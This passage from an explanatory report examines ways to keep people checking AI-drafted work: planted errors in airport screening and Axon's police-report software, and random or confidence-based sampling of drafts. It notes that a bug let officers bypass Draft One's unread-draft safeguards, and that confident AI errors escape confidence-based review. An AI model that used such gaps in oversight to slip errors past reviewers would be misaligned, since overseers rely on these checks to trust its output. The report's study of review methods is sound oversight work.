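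Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more fake threats also did better in these tests, and their odds of finding the real item rose by almost half for each standard deviation in the score. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the fake ones. In an earlier study they cite, screeners judged about a third of the fake images unrealistic. Scores from planted errors can therefore identify better reviewers but overstate how many real errors they find, as Lijo warned about errors in briefs.

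Planted errors can also distract reviewers from real ones. Buser and colleagues note that after the system reports that a bag contains no fake threat, a screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe. A reviewer who finds a planted error in a draft might similarly stop looking, so the software should return the draft for a full review.

### Silly sentences in police reports

Axon, a US maker of police body cameras, offers Draft One, software that drafts police reports from a camera's audio. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) reports that a police department can set the software to insert silly sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. This tests whether officers read the drafts, since an officer who does should notice and delete the sentence.

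Agencies do not have to use this option. According to Axon's user guide, each agency's administrators configure the safeguards. Axon's chief executive said the company was generally getting "not-great feedback" on the silly sentences, which suggests that many agencies dislike them but does not show how many have turned them on.

An officer who leaves a flying squirrel in the draft almost certainly didn't read that part, but deleting it doesn't show that the officer compared the report with the recording. A plausible mistake, such as the wrong colour of car, would test that much better, but it would be dangerous because a missed one could become evidence in court. Airport software avoids the equivalent problem by tracking which threats are fake and removing them. Police software would need to remove planted mistakes in the same way before anyone could file the report.

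An audit of real errors would avoid this risk, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that Draft One doesn't keep the first draft. Its logs record that an officer requested a draft and signed a statement about reviewing it, but not what the officer changed. EFF also reports that at least three times, a bug let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts. A California bill, SB 524, included a requirement that agencies keep the first draft for as long as the final report. With both versions and the recording, an auditor could count the AI's errors and see which ones the officer corrected.

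### Checking fewer outputs closely

When there is too little time to check everything properly, a team can check a random sample in full or concentrate on the outputs with the lowest AI confidence scores. Suppose a team receives 1,000 drafts a week, 100 of them wrong, and has 40 hours for review. It could spend 2.4 minutes on every draft or 12 minutes on each of 200. Suppose also that the 200 drafts with the lowest confidence scores include 60 of the wrong ones.

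The table uses Lijo's search model with an average search time of five minutes. The last column assumes that reviewers spend the first two minutes of any check opening the sources, so only the remaining time is useful for finding errors.

| Plan | Minutes per draft | Errors found | Errors found with a two-minute start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,000 | 2.4 | 38 | 8 |
| Check a random 200 | 12 | 18 | 17 |
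| Check the 200 with the lowest confidence | 12 | 55 | 52 |
| Check the 150 with the lowest confidence and a random 50 of the rest | 12 | 48 | 46 |

The last row assumes that the 150 lowest-confidence drafts contain 50 errors. Checking every draft briefly finds more errors than checking a random sample if reviewers can start searching at once, because in this model the first minutes on a draft find the most errors. If they have to open a filing first, the brief check finds very few. The random sample finds few errors under either assumption, but it lets the team estimate the AI's error rate. If reviewers record 18 wrong drafts in 200, the estimate is about 9% of all drafts, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5% to 14%. The team could then send the whole batch back, as in acceptance sampling, or pay for more review.

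Checking only the drafts the AI is least confident about finds the most errors but gives a misleading picture of the rest. In the example, 40 of the 800 confident drafts are still wrong, and nobody checks them. These errors may not look suspicious to the AI or to a person. An AI that takes a figure from the wrong column can report it with high confidence because the figure does appear in the table.

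*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models make confident errors when choosing the better of two responses. GPT-6 had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 25% to 41% of its errors. For JEV, a much cheaper model that returns only a verdict and its probabilities, the share was 12% to 21%. If people reviewed only the GPT-6 judgements with a confidence below 0.9 and found 90% of the errors there, they would find 53% to 68% of all its errors. Even if they found every error in those judgements, they would find at most 75% of the total.

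JEV's confidence predicted its errors less well when the worse response was more elaborately written. On longer prose with no reference to check it against, all the models tested did little better than chance, but their confidence stayed high. Confidence scores may therefore be an unreliable way to choose which AI-written reports a person should read. Li and colleagues recommend setting the confidence threshold using labelled examples from one's own work. They used the threshold to decide when a stronger AI, not a person, should take over from JEV.

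Adding a random sample solves part of the problem. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of text labelling by AI, tested a method that selects most items for human labelling because the AI is likely to be wrong about them, and 10% at random. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, instead divide the outputs into bands by the AI's confidence and check a random sample from each. They weight each band's result by its share of all the outputs, which works even if the AI is overconfident. In the last plan in the table, reviewers find about 45 errors in the 150 least confident drafts. If they also find 3 errors in the random 50, or 6%, they can estimate that the other 850 drafts contain 51. The estimated total is then about 96 errors in 1,000 drafts, close to the true 100.

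The estimate from one week is very uncertain, since 3 wrong drafts in 50 confident ones is compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Ten weeks at the same rate, with 30 wrong drafts in 500, would narrow the range to about 4% to 8%.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested the method on benchmark questions by treating only some of the answers as known. When they checked 200 of GPT-5.5's answers and divided the checks among confidence bands in proportion to each band's size, the typical error in estimating the model's accuracy was 2.46 percentage points. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, and would need about 260 answers to do as well. Checking the same number in every band raised the error to 4.56 points, worse than ignoring confidence scores altogether, because GPT-5.5 was highly confident in most of its answers and the equal split used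 too many checks on nearly empty bands.

### How long the trials lasted

Most of these tests were too short to show whether a remedy keeps working. Participants in the trials by Everett and by Ghosh worked for about an hour, and Atlassian's reviewers read a single proposal. The Accenture experiment was closer to ordinary work because professionals had almost three days and access to their usual sources, but it covered only two summaries. People may pay attention to orange highlighting the first time and ignore it after a few hundred documents, particularly if many of the marked passages are correct.

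Of these methods, seeded errors have by far the longest record, with four years of data from routine airport screening. The data show that seeded errors can measure detection in everyday work, but not that they improve it, because there was no comparison group without fake threats. Screeners' scores rose over the four years, possibly because the screeners became more skilful or came to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so some could have stayed in use for a long time. Sampled re-checking also has a long history in real work, at the National Center for Health Statistics, where it too served mainly to measure quality.

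A company could test the other remedies over a similar period without much extra work. For example, it could give highlighting to a random half of its reviewers for six months and plant the same kinds of error in everyone's drafts during the first and last months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 385 planted errors per group in each of those two months. With 20 reviewers in each group, that is about 20 errors per reviewer each month, or somewhat more if reviewers differ widely in skill. The planted errors should include some that the highlighter misses, so that the company can see whether reviewers still check unmarked text.
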